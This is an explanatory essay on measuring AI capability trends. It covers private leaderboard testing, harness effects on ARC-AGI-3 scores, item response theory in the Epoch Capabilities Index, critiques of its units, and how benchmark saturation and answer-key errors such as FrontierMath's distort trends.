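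Arena has not adopted two central recommendations from Singh and colleagues, who wanted the site to publish every private result permanently and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. It still allows multiple variants, subject to capacity, and sends the results only to the developer. Arena has made a smaller change to the test setup. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let a developer choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The later policy no longer includes this option.

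Private testing probably distorts rankings more than long trends. If the leading companies test a similar number of versions every year, luck inflates each record by a similar amount and the trend's slope hardly changes. Even an increase from 10 versions to 27 would add only about 5 points of luck, using the standard error above. Tuning for voters' tastes could distort the trend more if it becomes more common or more effective over time, because the trend would then reflect both better models and better knowledge of what voters like.

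### One model, many scores

A released model can still have very different scores on the same benchmark. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals players must work out for themselves. Faisal (2026) noted in *ARC Prize 2026* that it did so only with a special test setup. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to figures from ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

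In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

ARC Prize published a fuller comparison for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts:

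| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup | Cost, standard setup | Cost, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

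Changing only the effort setting moved the score by 45 points on the standard setup and by about 3 on the adapted one. More effort didn't always help, since the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. The highest setting was the cheapest on both setups, possibly because a model that thinks longer wastes fewer moves.

OpenAI's announcement led with 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that ARC Prize published both scores on launch day. The 99.9% is the best of six results on the adapted setup, and the max setting scored slightly lower. Picking the best of six lets luck raise the score a little, as private testing does, but here the gain is at most a few points and every result is public.

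Leaderboards can avoid the choice by showing several scores for a model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* draws a line through a model's results at different effort levels. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records claude-opus-5.5-high and claude-opus-5.5-max as separate entries. This is informative, but one release can then contribute several points to a trend, and a developer that offers many settings gets more weight than one that offers few.

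The number of attempts matters as well. Researchers can count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, or only if every attempt does. The table shows what happens with four attempts if each has the same independent chance of success:

| Success on a single attempt | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 6% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| 95% | more than 99.99% | 81% |

If these rows were three successive models, a trend based on at least one success would start near its maximum, while a trend based on four successes would show most of the progress still under way.

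*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

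Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five existing models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. These figures therefore don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general. The five models look worse than they would on a random sample of easy questions, so a trend from them to newer models would exaggerate the improvement. Comparing each model's success on one try with its consistent success is more informative, because it answered the same questions under both rules.

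Extra reasoning doesn't reliably close the gap. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and Kelly and colleagues found that more reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. A trend measured at maximum effort will therefore rise faster on some kinds of task than on others.

Researchers can also use cost per task to choose a score. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gave the winning score on an earlier benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, as 24% at $0.20 per task. The competition limits how much computing an entry can use. A year later the winning score was 91.25%, according to Faisal. A trend under a spending limit shows how much ability a given amount of money buys, so it reflects cheaper computing and more efficient software as well as better models. Without a limit, a developer can raise its score by spending more on each answer, so the trend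 may reflect larger budgets.

### The best score or a fixed setup

In July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI argued for testing models with the developer's own setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official test software, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history, the score on the public practice games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI's products already use these settings, and the company argues that tests should match how people use its models.

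The best achievable score is also the right one for judging danger. Whether a model could carry out a cyberattack depends on what it can do with good tools and plenty of time, and a score from a weak setup gives only a lower bound on that.

ARC Prize defends its standard setup as a fair comparison between developers, because every model gets the same minimal interface. It also thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It tests on the adapted setup too, and has committed to reporting both results with clear labels.

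Each approach can mislead over several years. When the best achievable score is used, every new model gets software built around its strengths, but few people rerun old models with that software, so improvements in tools look like improvements in the models. A fixed setup prevents this but can become outdated. If developers increasingly train models to rely on their earlier reasoning, a test that discards that reasoning will understate progress by more each year.

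The ARC-AGI-3 scores of OpenAI's models show how much can depend on the choice. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a single score for each release, without the setup:

| Release | Score on the results page | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | 7.78% | 7.8% | none published |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 99.95% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 100.00% | 70.3% | 100% |

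Treated as a trend, the scores on the results page jump 92 points in under two months and then barely change. Switching setups accounts for 37 points of that jump. On the standard setup, the first jump was 55 points, and the next model gained nearly 8 more. A trend on the adapted setup alone would presumably start well above 7.8%, given how much GPT-5.6 Sol improved on the practice games, but it would have no room to show progress after September.

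A fixed setup is the better default for measuring a trend in the models themselves, provided it still lets new models work roughly as their developers intended. The best achievable score is better for a history of what AI could do at each date. When a setup has to change, testers can run at least one older model on both versions to show how much of the next jump in scores comes from the setup. OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol comes close to this, but it used the public games, and the leaderboard scores come from a different set.

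## Which benchmarks are tracked, and how are they combined?

No single benchmark can track progress well over a long period, because each one separates models only over a limited range of ability. GPT-2 is much more capable than the original GPT, for instance, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. At the other extreme, o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly perfect scores on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of everyday reasoning, so it would not show the progress between them.

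Precision also falls well before a score reaches the maximum. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates how precisely a single score determines a model's position on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier implies an index value of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies about 176 ± 4. The post warns that the curves behind these estimates rest on very simplified assumptions, but any test with a maximum score loses precision near the top.

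Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Measuring a longer trend therefore requires combining several benchmarks on a common scale.

### Putting two tests on one scale

The usual method is item response theory, which comes from educational testing and lets examiners compare students who took different exams. Its standard formula is

probability of success = σ(a(θ − b))

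Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the test, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty. The symbol σ stands for the logistic curve, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If the discrimination is 1, the chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three. In education, the formula usually describes single questions. AI indices mostly apply it to a model's average score on a whole benchmark, because many benchmarks lack public results for each question.

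Suppose that an older model, A, took only an easy test and scored 50%. A newer model, B, scored 88% on the easy test and 27% on a hard one. If both tests have a discrimination of 1 and the easy test's difficulty is set at 0, then:

- A has an ability of 0, because σ(0) = 50%
- B has an ability of 2, because σ(2) = 88%
- the hard test has a difficulty of 3, because σ(2 − 3) = 27%

Only B took both tests, but its scores are enough to put the hard test on the same scale as the easy one. The formula predicts that A would score about 5% on the hard test. It can also estimate the ability of a third model, C, that took only the hard test. If C scored 73%, its ability is 4, four units above A's, even though A and C have no test in common.

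These distances depend on the assumed discrimination. If the hard test's discrimination were 2, the same scores would give it a difficulty of 2.5 and give C an ability of 3, putting C one unit ahead of B instead of two. B's scores alone aren't enough to determine which discrimination is right, but a second model's scores on both tests could be. If that model's easy-test score implied an ability of 3, it should get 50% on the hard test if the discrimination is 1 and 73% if it is 2. Estimating a long trend therefore requires many models that have taken both older and newer tests.

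The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale of its index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On that scale, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their discriminations are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model has to gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

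### The Rosetta Stone trend

Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. They included only models with results on at least four benchmarks, and their main analysis used data from 2023 onward. Epoch AI had run some of the tests itself in a consistent way. The other scores came from outside sources, whose test setups often differed between models.

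The researchers chose the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that together best predicted all the scores. As a fixed point, they set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its discrimination to 1. They did not use release dates or training compute, so they did not assume that newer or larger models are better.

The ability of record-setting releases rose by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This converts to 13 to 16 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on the paper's estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The exact figure depends on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130.

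Ho and colleagues then varied the data:

| Data used | Units per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, 2023 onward | 0.55 (0.45 to 0.67) |
| 100 random selections of the benchmarks | 0.54 (0.43 to 0.64) |
| Earlier models added, back to 2019 | 0.42 (0.37 to 0.46) |

The choice of period made the largest difference. Adding the earlier models lowered the estimate by almost a quarter, although they contributed only about 100 scores. Ho and colleagues consider those early estimates much less reliable because few models from before 2023 have enough scores.

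The random selections show that the trend doesn't depend on one or two benchmarks. They are weaker evidence that the choice of benchmarks is unimportant, because every selection came from the same pool. If the pool overrepresents some kinds of task, nearly every random selection from it will too.

In another check, Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The two fitted almost equally well, explaining 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores. They compared how well the curves predicted scores but not the resulting trends, so this check supports the general approach more than the figure of 0.55.

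They also looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to popular tests. They compared benchmarks from 2024 or later for which a leading developer had published a score with those for which none had. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks with published scores, or about two and a half months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks produced differences at least that large between 10% and 37% of the time, depending on which benchmark was used as the fixed point. The result is therefore compatible with no tuning, but with only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

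### The revised Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same approach to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks. It also states that Google DeepMind funded the Rosetta Stone paper, while the index is Epoch AI's own product.

Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry presented a new version of the method on November 4, 2026. According to Epoch AI's staff profile *Alexander Barry*, the new version uses a Bayesian model because it gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

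The Rosetta Stone method finds a single best-fitting ability for each model. The Bayesian method produces thousands of complete sets of abilities, difficulties and discriminations. Sets that explain the scores better appear more often. A model's published score is its average ability across these sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

The Bayesian version lets readers estimate how likely it is that one model is more capable than another. Before the revision, Epoch AI put OpenAI's o1 at 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The intervals overlap, but readers can't work out the probability that Gemini was more capable from the overlap, because errors in the two estimates may be related. For example, both scores could be too high if they depend on the same misjudged benchmark.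 Every set in the Bayesian version contains a value for both models, so the share of sets in which Gemini is ahead estimates that probability.

The revised method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier ones less influence on the scores. To be included, a model now needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment to each benchmark's scale. The Rosetta Stone paper required four scores of any size, which could admit a model tested only on benchmarks that were far too easy or too hard for it.

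The revision could not change the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which are 130 and 150 by definition. Both now have intervals of zero width, even though their abilities are no easier to measure than those of other models. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to these two. Fixing the two scores can also affect trends. If new data implied that the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 was 10% larger, the index would still show 20 points between them, and every other gap would shrink by about 9%. Progress would then seem slower in points per year, even if the underlying estimates for all the other models had stayed the same.

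Past scores can also change when the method stays the same. Epoch AI estimates all scores jointly, so new results for one model can slightly alter the scores of others. Quoting an index value therefore requires both the date of the data and the model's release date.

### Agreement between indices

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a separate capability scale to measure how fast the price of a given level of AI capability was falling. The scale uses 4,605 scores from 782 models on 64 benchmarks. Zhu first estimated the difficulty and discrimination of ten anchor benchmarks, which had scores from both older and newer models, then held those values fixed while placing everything else on the scale. Across 504 models, the scale's rank correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index is 0.930, where 1 would mean an identical order.

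That is weaker support for either index than it seems, because Zhu took the scores from Epoch AI's own collection. If a developer reported an inflated result, or a benchmark had wrong answers, the error could enter both scales. A simple calculation shows how much agreement this can create. Suppose that each index is the sum of three independent parts:

index = true ability + shared error + the index's own error

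The two indices can agree closely even when both are fairly poor measures of ability. If true ability and the shared error each have a variance of 1, and each index's own error has a variance of 0.1, the indices have a correlation of 2/2.1, or 0.95, with each other but only 1/√2.1, or 0.69, with true ability.

High correlations are also easy to get when the models range from weak old ones to strong new ones. Zhu's scale has a rank correlation of 0.880 with release date alone, across 757 models. As Zhu wrote, "Almost any competent capability measure would pass these checks." The correlation was 0.700 across 69 models in a more independent comparison, with Chatbot Arena's user votes. That figure may partly reflect the difference between what users like and what benchmarks test.

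A rank correlation also ignores the distances between models. Zhu removed six of the ten anchors because an audit had flagged them for possible contamination. The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the old and new scales. The estimated fall in prices changed much more, because it depends on how much list prices rise with each unit of capability. When Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, the estimated fall at constant capability went from 59% a year to 32%. Under the method chosen in advance, which allows for errors in those estimates, it went from 40% to 29%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

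Agreement about which models are better therefore doesn't guarantee agreement about how much better they are, which is what the speed of progress depends on.

### One ability or several

Combining all benchmarks into one number works only if models that do well on some tests tend to do well on the rest, and they mostly do. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the Rosetta Stone paper's single measure of ability explained 81% of the variation on average. But Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and often worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

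Zhu left open whether capability has one dimension or several. The usual check looks for patterns in the errors that remain after fitting one ability score per model, but too few models had been tested on the same benchmarks for this to work. A narrower check used answers to individual questions on five benchmarks. Model rankings based on each benchmark's own questions had a median correlation of 0.728 with the general scale, but the correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.098, so a model's general score is evidently a poor guide to how well it solves them.

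*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, separately measures ability on abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. It also includes estimates of how well various groups of people would do. The four-part index predicted left-out scores much better than a single index did, which is good evidence that combining these abilities into one number loses useful information.

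The data were barely sufficient for this, because only 6% of the possible scores existed. The calculation gave different answers on different runs, so the researchers added two assumptions to make the results more consistent. They assumed that human experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every ability, and that a new release in a model family is usually better than the one before it, with a larger expected gain after a longer gap between releases. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 of the older or smaller models differently.

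The second assumption, that newer models are better, is reasonable for filling in a model's missing scores. But it makes the four-part version weaker evidence of past progress, because it partly assumes the improvement that a trend is supposed to measure. This is a serious problem for the question-answering axis, since nobody had run the tests that best define it on frontier models. A single index is cruder, but Epoch AI can estimate it without this assumption.

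### What the tests leave out

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. A benchmark also needs a score between 0 and 1, which excludes leaderboards based on head-to-head votes. Epoch AI runs a benchmark itself only if that is easy to do.

These requirements favor tasks whose answers a program can check. Of the five benchmarks Epoch AI ran itself for the Rosetta Stone paper, three test mathematics, one tests coding and one tests graduate-level science. The outside benchmarks are more varied and include games, video and computer use, but only one tests creative writing. None requires a model to teach a student or run a physical experiment. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the collection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning.

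Zhu's collection includes two benchmarks built from paid professional work, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Only 11 of its 782 models have GDPval scores and only 12 have Remote Labor Index scores, so these benchmarks have little influence on the scale and add little to its coverage.

The lean toward mathematics and coding affects the trend if progress differs between fields. These are also fields where developers can train a model by automatically rewarding correct answers, so models may well have improved faster there than at work that is hard to grade. If so, an index dominated by such tests would overstate how fast AI has improved across all human work, though it could still be accurate about the kinds of task it includes.

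Fields with more benchmarks have more influence on a combined index, even if no one chose to weight them that way. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing any questions or answers, so the weights depend partly on how researchers happened to group their questions. The mix of benchmarks also changes over time. If most new benchmarks test coding, a new model that is unusually good at coding will rise further on the index than its improvement across all fields would justify.

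Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which show some of these differences. Weighting each field equally in a general index would be another useful check, though it would require deciding what the fields are. No set of weights is neutral, and an index for forecasting effects on employment should weight tasks differently from one for judging cyber risk.

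### Whether a point always means the same amount

Even perfect coverage would not settle how far apart to place the models on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but nothing comparable establishes that going from 130 to 140 on a capability index is the same improvement as going from 150 to 160. Lewis argues that without equal units, whether progress is described as "faster", "slower" or "exponential" depends as much on the chosen scale as on AI itself.

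The table illustrates the problem with four invented models, released a year apart, each scoring 10 index points higher than the last. The third column uses Epoch AI's rough rule, from when the index launched, that 5 points correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The fourth column applies the logistic curve to a fixed test with a difficulty of 130 and a discrimination of 0.1.

| Year | Index | Time horizon | Score on the fixed test |
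|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 1 hour | 50% |
| 1 | 140 | 4 hours | 73% |
| 2 | 150 | 16 hours | 88% |
| 3 | 160 | 64 hours | 95% |

All three columns describe the same models in the same order. Progress is steady on the index, accelerates when measured in hours, with gains of 3, 12 and then 48 hours, and slows on the fixed test, with gains of 23, 15 and then 7 percentage points.

Lewis first criticizes the Epoch Capabilities Index for its logistic curve. With a discrimination of 1, the curve treats a rise in score from 27% to 50% as one unit of ability and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. The data do not require this spacing, since the straight line in the Rosetta Stone paper fitted about as well. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the overall picture. The index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, so other reasonable curves should give similar charts,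 though the gap between two neighboring models could change noticeably.

Lewis thinks the larger problem is that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. Benchmarks released from 2024 onward have about 1.5 times the average discrimination of earlier ones. Item response theory can distinguish more sensitive tests from faster progress only by assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape. Without that assumption, the scores determine the order of the models but not the distances between them. Lewis accepts that the rise may have other explanations, including that most of the tested models are recent, so many of them score near the maximum on older benchmarks.

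Better tests would not fully solve this. If researchers built benchmarks with identical discriminations, so that each unit of ability always had the same effect on the odds of a correct answer, the scale would measure success on those questions in equal units. But someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't necessarily 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, and Lewis sees the same gap between benchmark success and general capability.

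Epoch AI, by contrast, describes its index as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150, and a change in slope means that progress has sped up or slowed down. It adds that other things people care about, such as time horizons, need not be linear in index points.

This is right in one sense. If the logistic formula holds, a 10-point gain multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor at any starting level. The factor is about 8 for ARC-AGI and 2.2 for WeirdML. "Linear" is therefore a precise claim about the odds of success on benchmarks. The claim that equal gains are "equally impressive" needs separate support, which people's impressions don't provide. The Rosetta Stone paper estimates that the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.6 times as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many users found it less impressive.

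Many useful statements about speed don't need a scale with equal units. If one country's best model reaches a certain level seven months after another's, the lag is seven months on any scale that keeps the models in order. If one developer took a year to go from one level to another and a rival took six months, the rival was faster over that stretch however the scale is spaced. A smooth change of scale can bend a trend only gradually, so a sharp corner at a particular date has to come from the models, the tests or chance, and researchers can look for its cause.

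The best reply to Lewis is to measure something that already has equal units, such as human working time. An hour is the same length anywhere on METR's chart, and zero has a clear meaning. Whether time horizons have grown exponentially therefore doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of unit.

Lewis replies that hours of human work are not units of capability. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719 minutes. In minutes, that increase is larger than all earlier progress up to Opus 4.5, but it is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 8 between a one-minute horizon and Opus 4.5. Counting doublings seems closer to what most people mean by progress in ability, though the data can't show that it is the correct measure.

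Human time also depends on who does the task. On maintenance tasks from METR's own codebase, METR's engineers were about 10 times as fast as the outside professionals it had hired. If experts were 10 times as fast on every task, using their times would shift the whole trend down without changing the doubling time. The doubling time would change if their advantage grew with the difficulty of the task.

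Money is the other natural anchor, and Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option. It is easier to see what a doubling of unemployment would mean for society than what an index value of 300 would mean. But economic figures respond late and depend on much besides capability, including how quickly companies adopt AI and whether developers sell it below cost. Using prices also does not always avoid the problem of unequal units. Zhu's price index is in dollars, but it has to hold capability constant, and its result changed with the spacing of the capability scale. The cost of doing one specified job to a fixed standard avoids this problem, but it measures progress only on that job.

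## What happens to a trend when tests hit their ceiling or contain errors?

A test with a maximum score can make steady progress look like a slowdown. If the best model's ability starts at 0 and rises by one unit a year, the logistic curve gives yearly scores of 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% on a test with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.

Errors in the answer key lower the ceiling. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, and models that solve those questions correctly get no credit, a perfect model scores 95%. An analyst who assumes a ceiling of 100% and converts the scores back into abilities will get these results:

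| Year | True ability | Score, correct key | Score, 5% of key wrong | Inferred ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 48% | −0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 69% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 84% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 90% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 93% | 2.6 |

The last model has an ability of 4, but the analyst infers 2.6. A straight line through the five estimates rises by 0.69 units a year instead of 1. The inferred gain also falls from 0.9 units in the first year to 0.4 in the last, so the analyst would wrongly report a slowdown.

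Even with a perfect answer key, a test can lose much of its precision near the maximum score. On a 100-question test, going from 50 correct answers to 51 raises the inferred ability by 0.04 units, or about two weeks of progress in this example. Going from 98 to 99 raises it by 0.7 units, or more than eight months.

### Keeping, dropping, replacing or rescaling a test

If researchers keep the saturated test and plot raw scores, the line flattens. In the example with a correct answer key, the best score rises by 19 points a year over the first two years and 5 points a year over the last two. A capability index can avoid this flattening by converting scores into abilities, but its results depend on a few questions at the top and on setting the ceiling correctly.

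Dropping the test can hide progress too. Suppose an average covers two tests, with difficulties of 0 and 3. A model with an ability of 3 scores 95% and 50%, for an average of 73%. The researchers then drop the easier test. Next year's model has an ability of 4 and scores 73% on the remaining test, so the published average doesn't change. An index that allows for difficulty avoids this problem, but dropping an old test can still leave it no way to compare newer models with early ones that took only that test.

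Replacing the test with a harder one distorts the trend in the opposite direction. On a test with a difficulty of 4, the five models would score 2%, 5%, 12%, 27% and 50%. The yearly gains grow from 3 points to 23, so the same steady progress looks like an acceleration.

Artificial Analysis often replaces the tests in its intelligence index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, four of the nine evaluations in version 5.0 are successors to tests now on its legacy list, and those four carry 45% of the weight. One of the four uses only 40 hard questions from a set of 70. Scores from two versions of the index therefore don't form one trend unless someone runs the same models on both.

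Rescaling means dividing each score by the highest score that a perfect model could get. It works if researchers know that maximum precisely, which they rarely do. The table applies different assumed ceilings to the faulty test above, where the true ceiling is 95%:

| Assumed ceiling | Inferred ability in year 4 | Fitted slope per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.6 | 0.69 |
| 96% | 3.5 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 4.0 | 1.00 |
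| 94% | 4.9 | 1.19 |

Misjudging the ceiling by one percentage point changes the slope by 10% to 19%. The effect would be much smaller if the researchers used only the first three years, when scores were still far from the maximum.

Researchers can also make a saturated test useful again by scoring it more strictly. On Humanity's First Exam, the five best models all reached 100% under the most lenient rule Kelly and colleagues applied to its families of questions, but not when they had to succeed every time. However, stricter rules increase the effect of faulty questions. If 5% of questions are wrong at random, only 81% of four-question families contain no error, so a rule that requires all four answers to be correct lowers the ceiling from 95% to 81%.

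### When does a test count as saturated?

Any rule for retiring tests needs a cutoff. Zhu looked at the share of leading models that scored within a given margin of a benchmark's ceiling. One benchmark in the data counted as saturated with a margin of 2%, three with 5%, and six with 10%.

The capability estimates were most precise for the best models, although Zhu had expected saturation to make them least precise there. The typical standard error fell from 0.187 in the weakest fifth of models to 0.084 in the strongest fifth, mainly because developers and testers run the leading models on more benchmarks. Saturated tests do less damage to an index when its compilers keep adding harder ones.

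In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) instead call a benchmark saturated when it can't reliably distinguish the leading models and their scores are close to the highest level it seems to allow. If the models are indistinguishable but their scores are far below that level, the benchmark has merely stagnated. The definition doesn't depend on human performance, because a test can still distinguish models that all beat humans.

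They applied this to 60 text-only benchmarks, which they chose mostly from developers' reports and highly cited papers. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the error expected from a limited number of questions, n:

standard error of the gap = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

saturation index = exp(−(gap / standard error)²)

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and near 0 when the gap is large compared with the error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

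Unusually, the index divides by √n, where the standard formula divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues did this to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, but it has a large effect. Suppose the top model scores 92% on a test with 2,500 questions and the fifth scores 88%. Dividing by √n treats the test as if it had only 50 questions and gives an index of 0.64, or moderate saturation. With the usual n, the index is practically zero, because a four-point gap on 2,500 questions is nearly five standard errors. Ignoring the number of questions altogether gives 0.99.

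Akhtar and colleagues' own checks support this. Only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, when they used the full number of questions, and 23% did when they ignored the number of questions. When they used the top three models instead of the top five, 48% stayed in the same category. The ranking of the benchmarks was much more stable, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

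The formula also doesn't measure whether scores are near the maximum possible, since it uses the best observed score in place of that maximum. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom report that one model scored 3% on 68 unsolved mathematics problems and four scored 0%. The formula gives these results an index of 0.78, which counts as high saturation, even though the models solved almost none of the problems. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their index can be high when scores are low, and they would call this stagnation.

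The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between private and public benchmarks. This is surprising because developers can't easily train on questions they have never seen, so private tests might be expected to last longer. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the true share among private tests would run from 7% to 93%. The study also used a single snapshot of scores, so it did not directly measure how fast either kind saturates. It gives little reason to think that secrecy is enough to keep a test useful, but it can't rule out a substantial benefit.

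A benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 43% among those under two years old to 55% among those over five, although this trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. Tests written by experts were also less saturated than others of similar age.

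### The FrontierMath revision

FrontierMath is the clearest case of errors changing a published record. On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the numbers of corrections and removals:

| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Left unchanged | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
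| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 172 | 295 |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 31 | 43 |

Earlier estimates of FrontierMath's error rate were far too low. When mathematicians reviewed a random sample of problems a second time, Epoch AI found that about 1 in 20 needed correction. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. The early figure may have been low because a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and a reviewer may not redo all the work. An analyst who had rescaled the scores using the best error rate published at the time would still have been badly wrong.

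If models could never get credit for a faulty problem, and the repaired problems are as hard as the rest, repairs would raise every score on Tiers 1–3 by a factor of 300/172, or 1.74. The best single run in October 2025, by GPT-5, would go from 29% to 51%, and Gemini 3 Pro's later score from 38% to 66%. The models would keep their order, and a score that had doubled would still have doubled. But progress in percentage points would be 74% faster, and the models would be much closer to the maximum.

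Tier 4 scores changed more than this calculation predicts. One model's reported score rose from 35% to 73%, while the rankings stayed similar. Leaving out the two public problems, these percentages correspond to 17 of 48 problems before the revision and 30 of 41 after it. The revision corrected only 12 problems, so even if the model had failed all 12 before and solved them all afterward, it would have reached 29. At least one extra success must have come from a new attempt at an unchanged problem, whether through luck or different settings.

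Random variation of that size would not be surprising. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but not the same six, for a total of eight different problems. The revision probably explains most, but not all, of the 38-point rise.

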